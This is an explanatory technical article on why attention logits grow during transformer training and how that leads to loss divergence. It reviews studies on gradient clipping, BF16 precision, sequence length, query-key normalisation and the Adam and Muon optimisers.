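# Attention-logit growth and divergence in transformers trained without gradient clipping: causes and remedies

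## Attention logits, softmax, gradients and clipping

Attention-logit growth is a form of training instability in transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models. A transformer computes a score, the attention logit, for each pair of positions in its input, and these scores determine how much information passes between them. In some training runs the scores grow by orders of magnitude, after which the model's error jumps and never comes back down. Engineers usually train with gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient, the signal used to update the network's weights. In *Better Models, Faster Training*, Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues (2026) at the drug company Merck deliberately trained a transformer without clipping. The model had 160 million weights and was trained on records of gene activity in single cells. It learned normally for more than half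 of the run and then collapsed.

### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word; in the Merck model, it is a gene that a cell expresses. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention step moves information between tokens.

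Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the architecture and gave each token three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network makes each of them by multiplying the token's vector by a learned matrix. The query of token i and the key of token j together determine how strongly i draws on j, and the value of j is what i then receives. The attention logit is their scaled dot product:

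zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₕ

Here dₕ is the number of entries in a query or key. A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths (norms) and the cosine of the angle between them, so a logit can become large because the vectors are long or because they point the same way. *QUEST* (2026) explains that a longer query scales up all of its token's logits, which sharpens that token's attention, while a longer key changes how much that key can contribute to every query.

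Attention divides the dot product of q and k by √dₕ to keep the logits at a moderate size. If the entries of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₕ, as Vaswani and colleagues noted. With 64 entries, its standard deviation is 8, and dividing by √64 reduces that to 1. The assumption is reasonable for a freshly initialised network, but training changes the lengths and directions of queries and keys while the divisor stays fixed.

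Each layer runs several attention computations, or heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The Merck model has 12 layers of 12 heads, with dₕ = 64. On a sequence of 8,192 tokens, a single head computes about 67 million logits. Researchers therefore usually track only the largest one, called the max logit, in a head, a layer or a batch of training examples.

Softmax turns the logits of one query into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

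aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zᵢₗ)

Token i then receives an average of all the values, weighted by aᵢⱼ. For example, a query with three keys might have logits of 2, 1 and 0, which become 20, 10 and 0 when multiplied by 10.

| | First key | Second key | Third key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention weights | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Logits × 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Attention weights | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

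The ranking of the keys has not changed, but attention that was spread across the tokens now falls almost entirely on one. The weights depend only on the gaps between logits, because the ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference between their logits. Adding 1,000 to all three logits would therefore leave the weights unchanged, while multiplying them by 10 makes every gap ten times larger.

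### How training changes the weights

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a measure of its prediction error. For models that predict missing or upcoming tokens, the loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A loss of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 20, and a loss of 10 to about 1 in 22,000.

Backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss. It works back from the loss through the layers, multiplying at each one by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of that layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. The result is the gradient, a list with one derivative per weight. The gradient's norm is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out that a product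 of Jacobians can shrink to zero or explode, just as a product of ordinary numbers can.

An optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move at each step. Most recipes begin with a warm-up, in which η rises linearly from near zero to its peak. The Merck group used a warm-up of 10,000 steps and then held η at 0.0001. Weight decay counteracts growth in the weights by pulling each one slightly towards zero at every step.

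The standard optimiser is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived from an earlier method, Adam. For each weight θ with gradient gₜ at step t, it keeps a running mean of the gradient and a running mean of the squared gradient:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Both means start at zero, so the optimiser corrects their early bias, with m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ), and then updates the weight:

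θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η [ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λ θₜ ]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ is the strength of weight decay. The fraction divides a gradient by the recent size of gradients, so multiplying every gradient in a run by 1,000 would hardly change the steps. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly older gradients lose weight in the two means. The mean of squares covers roughly the last 1,000 steps when β₂ = 0.999 and roughly the last 20 when β₂ = 0.95.

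The common software libraries use this form, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value for language models. Loshchilov and Hutter's original differs only in that the peak learning rate does not multiply the decay term. Weight-decay values from different papers can therefore be compared only if one knows which form each used. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the original form with λ = 0.0001, which at full learning rate removes one part in 10,000 of a weight per step. The library form with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001 removes a tenth as much, even though its λ is a thousand times larger.

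Gradient clipping acts before the optimiser does. Pascanu and colleagues proposed it for recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one element at a time. In its usual form it takes the norm G of the whole gradient, over all weights in the network, and compares it with a threshold c:

if G > c, replace g by (c / G) g

With a threshold c of 1, clipping rescales a gradient of (3, 4), which has norm 5, to (0.6, 0.8) and keeps its direction. Pascanu and colleagues suggested choosing c based on the average norm over many updates, but most recipes now fix it at 1. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that value for a whole family of language models, the largest with 375 billion weights. Clipping limits the gradient that reaches the optimiser but puts no limit on the logits.

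| Setting | Sadashivaiah and colleagues, stress test | Wortsman and colleagues, defaults | *K2-Horizon*, 375B model, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁, β₂ | 0.9, 0.999 | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.95 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0001 | varied, 0.0003 to 0.3 | 0.00014 |
| Warm-up steps | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Clipping threshold | none | 1 | 1 |

The Merck stress test thus departs from current large-scale practice in its longer-memoried β₂ as well as in the missing clip.

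### Layer normalisation

Transformers also contain a device that keeps the vectors inside the network at a steady size. For a vector x whose entries have mean μ and standard deviation σ,

LayerNorm(x) = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

where γ and β are learned, one pair per entry. The original transformer applied this after each attention step (post-LN). Most current models, the Merck one included, apply it before (pre-LN), so that attention always receives a normalised vector.

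Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed why moving from post-LN to pre-LN helped. A post-LN model for German–English translation scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-LN models trained well without warm-up. They attribute the difference to the gradients at initialisation, which are large near the output of a post-LN network and well behaved in a pre-LN one. Their proof sets the query and key matrices to zero, which makes every logit zero and every attention weight equal, so it does not show that pre-LN prevents logits from growing later in training.

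A short calculation shows where the gap lies. With γ at 1 and β at 0, a normalised vector of d entries has length √d, whatever came in. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A query is then at most ‖W_Q‖√d long and a key at most ‖W_K‖√d, which gives

|zᵢⱼ| ≤ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ d / √dₕ

The Merck model has d = 768 and dₕ = 64, so the upper bound on its logits is 96 times the product of the two spectral norms. Pre-LN fixes the factor of 96 but does not limit the norms, and if both norms double, the bound rises fourfold. Wortsman and colleagues suspected that this quadratic dependence on the size of the weights causes the instability.

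### BF16 precision

Most large training runs do much of their arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit number format. BF16 has eight exponent bits, the same as ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, so it can represent values about as large. It has only seven fraction bits, which give two to three significant decimal digits. The spacing between neighbouring numbers widens as the numbers grow, from 1/128 just above 1 to 4 between 512 and 1,024.

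Rounding large logits to BF16 matters because softmax depends on small differences between them. Logits of 1,001 and 1,000 should give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, the same as logits of 1 and 0, but BF16 rounds both to 1,000, which makes the weights equal. Attention software commonly sums dot products in 32 bits to limit such errors, but if the queries and keys have already been rounded to BF16, the resulting errors in the logits grow with the logits' size.

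In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rounding in the final layer, whose output logits, unlike attention logits, score every token in the vocabulary. Lower precision in that layer made training fail earlier, while 32-bit precision kept it stable for as long as they trained. They normalised queries and keys in all runs to keep attention from affecting the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether rounding does similar harm inside attention.

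### Spikes and divergence

A loss spike is a sudden rise in loss from which training recovers. Spikes are common in large runs. *COPUS* (2026) reports about 20 in the training of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-weight language model. The engineers responded by going back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch of data that had set off the spike.

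*K2-V2* (2025), on a language model with 70 billion weights, defines a spike relative to the median loss over a trailing window of about 1% of the run. A step counts as a spike if its loss is above that median by more than five times the typical deviation within the window. The team rolled back only when the loss stayed high, and let narrow spikes pass because these often correct themselves. The monitor for *K2-Horizon* also triggers a rollback when the loss stays high, which it defines as ten consecutive steps above 0.97 with at least one above 1.2.

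Divergence is a rise in loss from which training does not recover, and it can be slow. Chen and colleagues trained two models of 404 million weights whose losses were almost the same for most of training, until the one with the higher learning rate stopped improving and its loss began to climb steadily. Wortsman and colleagues also studied slow divergence, and excluded fast spikes as a different phenomenon from which training often recovers. The Merck run had features of both, because its loss rose as fast as a spike and then stayed high.

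In such reports, "permanent" always means that training did not recover before the run ended. Sadashivaiah and colleagues stopped at 80,000 steps, and the break came at about step 55,600, so their statement that training could not recover rests on about 24,000 steps after the break. Production runs provide weaker evidence, because a team that rolls back training after a wide spike never learns whether the run would have recovered without the rollback.

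### The proposed chain of causes

The usual explanation joins these pieces into a sequence, and recent training reports describe parts of it. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a BF16 run of a model for tabular data, without normalised queries and keys. The product of the spectral norms of the query and key matrices grew first, and abrupt rises in gradient norm and loss followed. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) links enlarged queries and keys in a language model to growing attention logits and, eventually, to spikes in the gradient norm.

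Both accounts establish an order of events, which is weaker than a cause. Too high a learning rate, for instance, could enlarge the weights and separately destabilise the loss. The explanation holds only if each step really produces the next:

1. **Norm growth.** Training lengthens the queries and keys, chiefly by enlarging the matrices that produce them.
2. **Logit growth.** Longer queries and keys have larger dot products, and the max logit keeps rising.
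3. **Softmax saturation.** The gaps between logits become so wide that softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token.
4. **Gradient explosion.** The gradient norm rises by orders of magnitude above its recent level. This link is the least obvious, since Vaswani and colleagues introduced the square root out of a suspicion that large logits make the gradients of softmax extremely small.
5. **Divergence.** Updates computed from the exploding gradients damage the weights, and the loss rises and does not recover before the run ends.

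## Training runs in which growing logits ended in divergence

The Merck stress test compared two versions of one model, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention. Sigmoid attention passes each logit separately through an S-shaped function to give an attention weight between 0 and 1, so the weights for one query do not have to sum to 1. Sadashivaiah and colleagues trained both versions without gradient clipping, on sequences of 8,192 tokens and in BF16 arithmetic. The training task was to fill in hidden genes, which made up 15% of each sequence.

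The softmax model's loss fell from about 10 to about 3 over the first 40,000 steps. At about step 55,600 it jumped to more than 10 and did not come back down. The gradient norm rose from about 100 to 1.6 million, and the max logit in the first layer rose from about 20 to 230 million. The sigmoid model finished all 80,000 steps. Its loss fell steadily to about 3, and its gradient norm stayed between 10 and 100. The group attributes this stability to the shape of the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4 however large the logit.

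### Limits of the Merck comparison

The same group also trained models of this size under ordinary conditions, with the gradient clipped at a norm of 1, and all of them remained stable.

| Attention | Tokens per sequence | Clipping threshold | Planned steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax and sigmoid | 2,048 | 1 | 515,000 | Stable |
| Softmax and sigmoid | 4,096 | 1 | 515,000 | Stable |
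| Softmax | 8,192 | None | 80,000 | Diverged at about step 55,600 |
| Sigmoid | 8,192 | None | 80,000 | Stable |

The softmax run that failed used sequences of 8,192 tokens without gradient clipping, while the stable softmax runs used 4,096 tokens with clipping. The group reports no softmax run that changed only one of these, so either change, or both together, could have caused the failure. Clipping would also have altered the run long before it failed, because a threshold of 1 scales a gradient of norm 100 down by a factor of 100.

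The two runs provide only limited evidence for sigmoid attention. Its unclipped run lasted less than a sixth as long as a full training run. The group lists a single random seed, 42, so each arm appears to be one run. There was also no softmax arm with normalised queries and keys, which would have shown whether keeping the logits small is enough to keep softmax attention from diverging. In the clipped runs, softmax and sigmoid attention used different GPU code. If the stress test did too, its two arms may have differed in their rounding errors as well as in their formulas.

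The stress test is least informative about the order of events, which matters most for the proposed chain of causes. Sadashivaiah and colleagues plot the loss, the gradient norm and the max logit in separate panels and describe the last two as rising simultaneously. They do not report whether one started rising slightly earlier. The plots cover 80,000 steps, so a lead of 100 steps would take up about a thousandth of the width and would be hard to see.

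The size of the final logits is a clue to the timing. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, here 0.0001, so a weight can move by about 0.1 in 1,000 steps. A head's query and key matrices have 64 × 768 entries each. If every entry moved by 0.1 in the same direction, the spectral norm of each matrix would grow by about 22, and the upper bound on the logits, 96 times the product of the two norms, would be in the tens of thousands.

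Logits take far longer than that to reach 230 million. They may have grown for thousands of steps before the loss diverged, which would fit the proposed causal chain. Or most of the growth may have come long afterwards, in which case the figure mainly describes a model that had already failed.

### Vision transformers with 8 billion weights

Researchers at Google had met a similar failure three years earlier in vision transformers that classify images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The largest one with ordinary dense layers had 4 billion weights. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) set out to build a much larger model, but at around 8 billion weights, their models began to diverge after a few thousand steps.

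They describe one such run in more detail. At a learning rate of 0.001, the loss fell normally at first but began to rise steadily within 2,000 steps. The attention logits quickly passed 50,000, and softmax gave nearly all the weight to a single patch. The loss and the gradients then became unstable. In this account, logit growth and saturation came before the instability, as they must if they caused it.

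The team concluded that the large logits caused the divergence, because the same model trained normally once they normalised its queries and keys. Developers of earlier vision transformers had avoided the problem by lowering the learning rate as models grew, from 0.001 to 0.0004 for ViT-H. This suggests that the failure depends on learning rate as well as model size.

Long sequences, by contrast, do not seem necessary for divergence. The team's recipe for the final 22-billion-parameter model uses 256 tokens per image, 1/32 of the sequence length in the Merck stress test.

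### The same failure in small models

Few groups have enough compute to make an 8-billion-parameter model diverge repeatedly. Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind reproduced the failure with less compute by training small language models at high learning rates. They used seven peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3, 512-token sequences of web text and, by default, 100,000 steps per run.

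Models without normalised queries and keys diverged once the learning rate was high enough, and larger models diverged at lower learning rates. The failure appeared in two models whose sizes differed about a thousandfold. It became more common as models grew either wider or deeper.

To compare whole sweeps, they defined a measure called learning-rate sensitivity:

sensitivity = average over η of [ min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ* ]

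Here ℓ(η) is the final loss on held-out text at peak learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training and ℓ* is the best final loss in the sweep. Taking the minimum means a run whose loss explodes counts no more than a run that learned nothing.

For example, a model that gives equal probability to all 32,101 tokens in the vocabulary has a loss of about 10.4. If six of the seven runs reach a loss of 3 and the seventh fails completely, the sensitivity is (10.4 − 3) / 7, or about 1.1. In the actual sweeps, sensitivity rose with model size, and models without normalised queries and keys were considerably more sensitive than those with them.

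These runs clipped the gradient at a norm of 1 by default, so clipping alone does not prevent divergence. Divergence does not always require a high learning rate either. The Merck model diverged at a rate of 0.0001, a third of the lowest rate in the sweeps, although it had longer sequences and no clipping.

Wortsman and colleagues also tested whether softmax was the cause. They replaced it with a squared ReLU, which sets negative logits to zero and squares positive ones, and divided the result by the square root of the sequence length. The logits still grew and training became unstable. This result complicates the Merck group's focus on softmax but does not contradict their finding, because a squared ReLU has no upper limit, whereas a sigmoid never gives a weight above 1.

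### The 10,000 threshold

The sweeps also gave a warning sign early in training. For each run, Wortsman and colleagues recorded the max logit at step 2,000 in the first layer, where logits were typically largest. Values from much earlier steps were not very informative, and the unstable runs had diverged long before much later ones. At step 2,000, the learning rate was still warming up and had reached only 40% of its peak.

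Every run with a max logit above 10,000 at that step diverged. Wortsman and colleagues then fitted a quadratic curve of max logit against model size for each learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed 10,000 at the next size they planned, 4.8 billion weights. They trained that model to test the prediction. It diverged, and its max logit was close to the predicted value.

The group predicted this before training the model, whose size was outside the range they had fitted, so the result is good evidence that the max logit is a useful warning of divergence. It is weaker evidence that large logits cause divergence, because learning rate and model size also varied across the sweeps. The group also tested the prediction only once, at one learning rate.

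### Imposing large logits on a small model

A further experiment changed the logits directly. Wortsman and colleagues took a model with 10 million weights and rescaled every query and key before computing the logits:

g(x) = √κ · x / √(mean of xᵢ²)

After this step, the entries of every query and key have a root mean square of √κ. The logit between an unrelated query and key then has a standard deviation of κ, by the same calculation that justifies dividing by √dₕ. κ therefore sets the scale of the logits, however large the weights that produce the queries and keys.

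The loss began to worsen at a κ of around 1,000. By 10,000, it was higher than that of a bigram model, which has no attention or feed-forward layers and predicts each token from the previous one alone.

This is the most direct evidence from the early work that large logits themselves make a model learn badly, because the researchers set their size by hand. But the rescaling held the logits at the chosen scale throughout training, so the experiment does not show whether logits that grow during a run make the gradients explode. It also used only one small model. The value of 1,000 is not directly comparable with the threshold of 10,000, because κ sets the scale of all the logits and the threshold applies only to the largest one.

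### Random seeds and noisy data

Zhang, Garg and colleagues at Oxford and Meta trained each configuration with 20 random seeds to measure how much chance contributes to divergence (*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, 2026). They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest earlier value for at least 600 consecutive steps.

In one example, four training runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model differed only in their seed. Two diverged, a third had loss spikes but soon recovered, and the fourth remained stable. A single diverging run, such as Merck's softmax run, therefore gives little idea of how often the same settings would fail.

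The experiments also nearly cover the case missing from the Merck design. The models used softmax attention over sequences of 8,192 tokens, with gradients clipped at a norm of 1 and no normalisation of queries and keys. On clean text, at the group's standard learning rate, none of the 20 seeds diverged within 20,000 steps at any model size up to 5.2 billion weights. Softmax attention over long sequences is therefore not enough to cause divergence in that many steps.

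The group then provoked divergence either by raising the learning rate on clean text or by keeping it fixed and inserting random tokens into the documents. To make a fraction α of the final text noise, they added α / (1 − α) random tokens for every original token, which is one for one at 50% noise.

Noise drawn from only five tokens did the most harm. In a model with 540 million parameters, no run diverged when this noise made up 30% of the text, but all 20 diverged at 70%. Greater depth made models more likely to diverge, while width mattered much less. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged on 3 of 20 seeds with only 5% noise.

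In both kinds of experiment, divergence went with large logits, but at different levels.

| | Source of instability | Step measured | Max logit above which runs diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues | High learning rate | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | High learning rate | 1,000 | about 4,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Noisy data | 1,000 | about 1,800 |

Zhang and colleagues expected a threshold below 10,000 for high learning rates, because their warm-up was shorter and they measured earlier. Their thresholds held in models with 540 million to 2.8 billion weights, and in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights.

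These thresholds apply to configurations, not individual runs. In these experiments, when a configuration's logits passed the threshold, at least one of its 20 seeds diverged. Every run that diverged had passed it, but so had some runs that remained stable.

The gap between 1,800 and 4,000 is harder to explain if growing logits simply cause divergence. Runs with high learning rates diverged only after their logits passed 4,000, but logits in the runs with added noise never reached that level, even at noise levels where every run failed. Zhang and colleagues infer that the two kinds of failure have different mechanisms. At the least, logit size alone does not determine whether a run fails.

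### Sequence length and precision

The Merck design also did not show whether longer sequences or BF16 rounding contributed to the failure. Hajra (2025), in *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability*, varied both in a model with almost the same dimensions as Merck's. Hajra trained the model to predict the next token in English books, with a learning rate of 0.0006 and gradients clipped at a norm of 1.

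Hajra trained models in BF16 on sequences of different lengths, keeping the number of tokens per batch constant. Training was stable with sequences of 512 tokens and diverged at about 2,000 and 8,000. The max logit grew more with longer sequences and less when each query and key vector had more entries. With sequences of about 2,000 tokens, models with 64 or 128 entries per vector became unstable, while models with 256 or 384 did not.

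Numerical precision determined whether large logits led to divergence. With 32-bit arithmetic, the model remained stable at both lengths where BF16 training diverged. If this holds more widely, logit growth causes divergence only in combination with another factor, such as coarse rounding. Both arms of the Merck test used BF16, so the test cannot show whether 32-bit arithmetic would have prevented the softmax model from diverging.

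Hajra reports that the logits grew rapidly before training became unstable. Hajra measured the logits in separate 32-bit runs, because numerical errors in failing BF16 runs can produce logit spikes that hide the underlying growth. The evidence for that order is therefore incomplete, since it compares the logits of a 32-bit run that survived with the loss of a BF16 run that failed.

Hajra trained four runs at each of four model sizes and two lengths, and found that larger models became unstable more often within 25,000 steps.

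| Sequence length | 6.5M weights | 35.4M weights | 100.3M weights | 733.5M weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 tokens | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| About 4,000 tokens | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Hajra attributes the effect of length to the rank of the logit matrix, the number of independent patterns that combine to form its rows. For a sequence of n tokens, a head computes an n × n matrix of logits from queries and keys with dₕ entries each, so the matrix's rank is at most dₕ. In text, each token often depends on many of its near neighbours, and capturing all these dependencies requires a rank that grows with n. Hajra argues that the model compensates for the insufficient rank with larger and larger logits.

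Two interventions support this account. When Hajra replaced one of the 12 heads with a head that could attend only to nearby tokens, training remained stable for the 20,000 steps observed, even with sequences of about 32,000 tokens. Hajra also randomly blocked some of the connections between each token and roughly the 100 before it. Blocking 90% of them kept the logits low and training stable, while blocking 10% or 50% did not.

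The Merck model reads lists of genes and predicts hidden ones, so nearby genes may matter less than nearby words do in text. Hajra expects the effect to be weaker where attention patterns are naturally sparse.

Zhang and colleagues' runs on clean text were stable with 8,192 tokens, whereas these runs failed with about 2,000. Differences between the models could explain this. Zhang and colleagues used 128 entries per query and key, along with rotary position embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens by rotating the queries and keys. Hajra found that models with these embeddings were considerably more stable than models without any position encoding.

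### Instability without permanent divergence

Engineers had to intervene during the training of a 32-billion-parameter language model at Marin, an open AI laboratory. Persistent loss spikes began around step 70,000, according to *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025).

The team tightened the clipping threshold, skipped steps with unusually large losses or gradients, and clipped the updates themselves. Marin reported at the time that none of these changes made much difference. The team also noticed that a spike in the size of the updates always came before a spike in the loss. This matches the last step in the proposed chain, in which bad updates damage the weights, but it does not show what made the updates large.

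According to Marin's retrospective, the loss settled after the team switched at step 80,000 to an architecture that normalises queries and keys. This is indirect evidence that the attention logits caused the instability. The run also recovered from its earlier spikes, so it was repeatedly unstable but did not permanently diverge.

Large logits can also slow learning without causing a collapse. *MERIT* (2025) reports that the max logit rises markedly when models train on very large batches, and links this rise to the poor performance of existing optimisers in that setting.

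In other runs, the growth stops without intervention. According to a post on the machine-learning blog kexue.fm, the max logit in Moonlight, a language model with 16 billion weights, peaked at about 120 and then fell. The post attributes this to weight decay, but adds that weight decay is less effective at keeping larger models stable, and that making it strong enough would noticeably worsen their performance.

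## Why query and key norms grow

Researchers have proposed at least six reasons why query and key norms can keep growing despite weight decay. Most involve the attention formula or the optimiser, but one is rounding error in GPU code, and another is that larger logits can help a model predict better.

### Norm growth or alignment

Attention logits can grow because the queries and keys become longer or because they point in more similar directions. In runs where the logits grew, Wortsman and colleagues found that the norms of the queries and keys increased, but the cosine similarity between them did not.

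Better alignment between queries and keys can also increase the logits only by a limited factor. Two random 64-dimensional vectors typically have a cosine of about 1/8 in magnitude, and a cosine can't exceed 1, so perfect alignment would make a typical logit only about eight times larger. Growth by a factor of thousands therefore has to come mostly from the norms.

Wortsman and colleagues suspect that attention logits become large before other values do because they depend quadratically on the weights. Doubling the query and key weights quadruples the logits, whereas doubling the weights of an ordinary layer only doubles its output, because the layer multiplies its input by one matrix. Attention logits were the only feature with this quadratic dependence that they tested.

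The argument explains why the logits grow faster than the weights, but not why the weights grow. It also implies that the outputs of other layers should grow at the same time, but more slowly.

Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability*, trained a language model with 830 million weights that converged at a learning rate of 0.006 and diverged at 0.008. In the diverging run, the outputs of three kinds of layer became more than twice as large as in the converging run: the layers that produce the queries, keys and values, the layers that process the output of attention, and the last layer of each feed-forward block.

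Rybakov and colleagues infer that the query and key layers are the main cause of divergence. Normalising the queries and keys let the model train at a learning rate of 0.04 but not 0.06, and normalising the other two outputs as well did not raise that limit. They used one random seed and widely spaced learning rates, so they could have missed a small benefit from the extra normalisation.

### How far 100 steps can move a logit

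The Merck model has a width of 768, heads with 64 entries per query and key, and a learning rate of 0.0001. To see how quickly the quadratic dependence can take effect at this size, suppose that every entry of the input is 1 and that AdamW raises every weight in a head's query and key matrices by the full learning rate for 100 steps.

Each weight then rises by 0.01. Each entry of the query adds up 768 such changes, which makes 7.68, and so does each entry of the key. Leaving the starting weights aside, the logit is

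64 × 7.68² / √64 ≈ 470

After 200 steps it would be about 1,900, and after 1,000 steps about 47,000.

Real updates are much less aligned. Gradients from different batches often have opposite signs for the same weight, so many steps cancel. Most inputs also point in different directions from the weight change. The changes to the query and key matrices must match for the longer vectors to produce a larger dot product.

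| 100 steps | Change in each weight | Typical query entry | Typical logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned steps, matching inputs | 0.01 | 7.68 | 470 |
| Aligned steps, random inputs | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| Steps with random signs, random inputs | 0.001 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

The Merck group's final max logit was 230 million. Allowing for warm-up, the learning rates over their 80,000 steps add up to 7.5. By the same arithmetic, if every weight moved that far in perfect alignment, the logit would reach about 265 million. No real run stays that well aligned, so something besides steady updates to the two matrices probably contributed.

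One possible cause is γ, the learned gain in layer normalisation, which multiplies the input to both the query and key matrices. A gain ten times larger makes the logits 100 times larger. In *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, Qi, He and colleagues (2025) saw the norm of this gain jump in a vision transformer run that crashed, but change smoothly in a successful run. AdamW can also briefly take steps larger than the learning rate after gradients jump.

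### The size of Adam's updates

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, trace the growth to the optimiser. They model the gradient of a w × w matrix as a fixed signal μ plus random noise whose mean square is n², with separate values for each weight. An idealised Adam update, before the learning rate, is the mean gradient divided by its root mean square:

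Δᵢⱼ = μᵢⱼ / √(μᵢⱼ² + nᵢⱼ²)

Their Proposition 3.2 gives a lower bound on the spectral norm of this update:

‖Δ‖ ≥ √w · √(1 − average of nᵢⱼ² / (μᵢⱼ² + nᵢⱼ²))

The squared entries of Δ sum to w² times the expression under the second root. The squared singular values have the same sum, and there are w of them, so the largest squared value is at least that sum divided by w, which gives the bound.

For a matrix of width 768, the spectral norm of Adam's update is at least 27.7 without noise, 19.6 with equal amounts of signal and noise, and 2.8 with noise ten times as strong as the signal. Making the matrix four times wider doubles each bound, because Adam gives every weight a step of similar size, however small the gradient, and wider matrices have more weights.

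But a large update does not necessarily increase the matrix's norm. It may point against the existing weights, or the next update may undo it. The proposition also applies to any square matrix, so it explains why attention logits in particular cause problems only when combined with the quadratic dependence.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that a lower learning rate could offset the effect of width, but they object that low rates usually give worse models and that layers of different widths would each need their own rate. Wortsman and colleagues tried something close to this, reducing the learning rate of each linear layer in proportion to its width. Their models still needed normalised queries and keys at high learning rates, so width can't be the whole explanation.

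### Muon's effect on logits

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix M can be written as U Σ Vᵀ, where U and V hold pairs of directions and Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which M stretches along them. Muon computes a running sum of gradients, keeps its directions and sets all its singular values to 1:

O = U Vᵀ

A common version multiplies O by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension, which makes the entries of the scaled update about as large as those of a typical Adam update.

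In *Advancing Muon Further on its Scale-up Journey*, the kexue.fm post that describes Moonlight's logits, Su (2025) says that max logits explode more readily under Muon than under Adam. Su assumes that Adam's updates act mainly along a few directions, while Muon's act along all of them. A Muon update would then be more likely to contain a direction close to one in which the weight matrix is already strong. If the two add up, the matrix's spectral norm grows. Su argues that such coincidences are still rare, which would explain why only a few heads in each layer have exploding logits.

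This argument has two problems. First, when two directions coincide, the update can either strengthen or weaken the existing one, so the argument also needs a reason for the updates to keep the same sign. Second, a Muon update has the smallest possible spectral norm for a given Frobenius norm, because its singular values are all equal. For a 768 × 768 matrix, its spectral norm is 5.5 before multiplying by the learning rate. An Adam update with the same Frobenius norm has a spectral norm of at least 5.5, and 154 if it acts along a single direction, so Muon should be the safer optimiser over a single step.

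Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, offers a reason why the norm might still grow over many steps. If D is the change to a matrix W, and the norm is now the square root of the sum of squared entries, then

‖W + D‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, D⟩ + ‖D‖²

where ⟨W, D⟩ adds up the products of matching entries. Li assumes that rescaling W would leave the loss unchanged, as it nearly does when a normalisation layer follows. The gradient then has no component along W, the middle term vanishes and the last term makes the norm grow at every step.

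Under plain gradient descent, the gradient shrinks as the matrix grows, so this growth slows and the norm rises as the fourth root of the number of steps. Muon discards the size of the gradient, so the norm rises as the square root. Training 16 times longer would double the norm under gradient descent and quadruple it under Muon.

Li calls the assumption a strong idealisation, and tested its main consequence at only one checkpoint. The assumption is especially doubtful for query and key matrices, since doubling either one doubles the logits unless the model normalises its queries and keys. Adam also discards most of the information about the gradient's size, so the comparison with gradient descent does not show that Muon is worse than Adam.

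Measurements of weights under Muon have given mixed results, but Muon can evidently enlarge weights throughout the network. In *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026), weight norms reached about 156 under Muon and about 70 under AdamW within 950 steps, at the learning rates chosen for the main experiments. *Musec* (2026) reports spectral norms of 300 to 400 at a learning rate of 0.2, with the value, output and feed-forward matrices growing as much as the query and key matrices.

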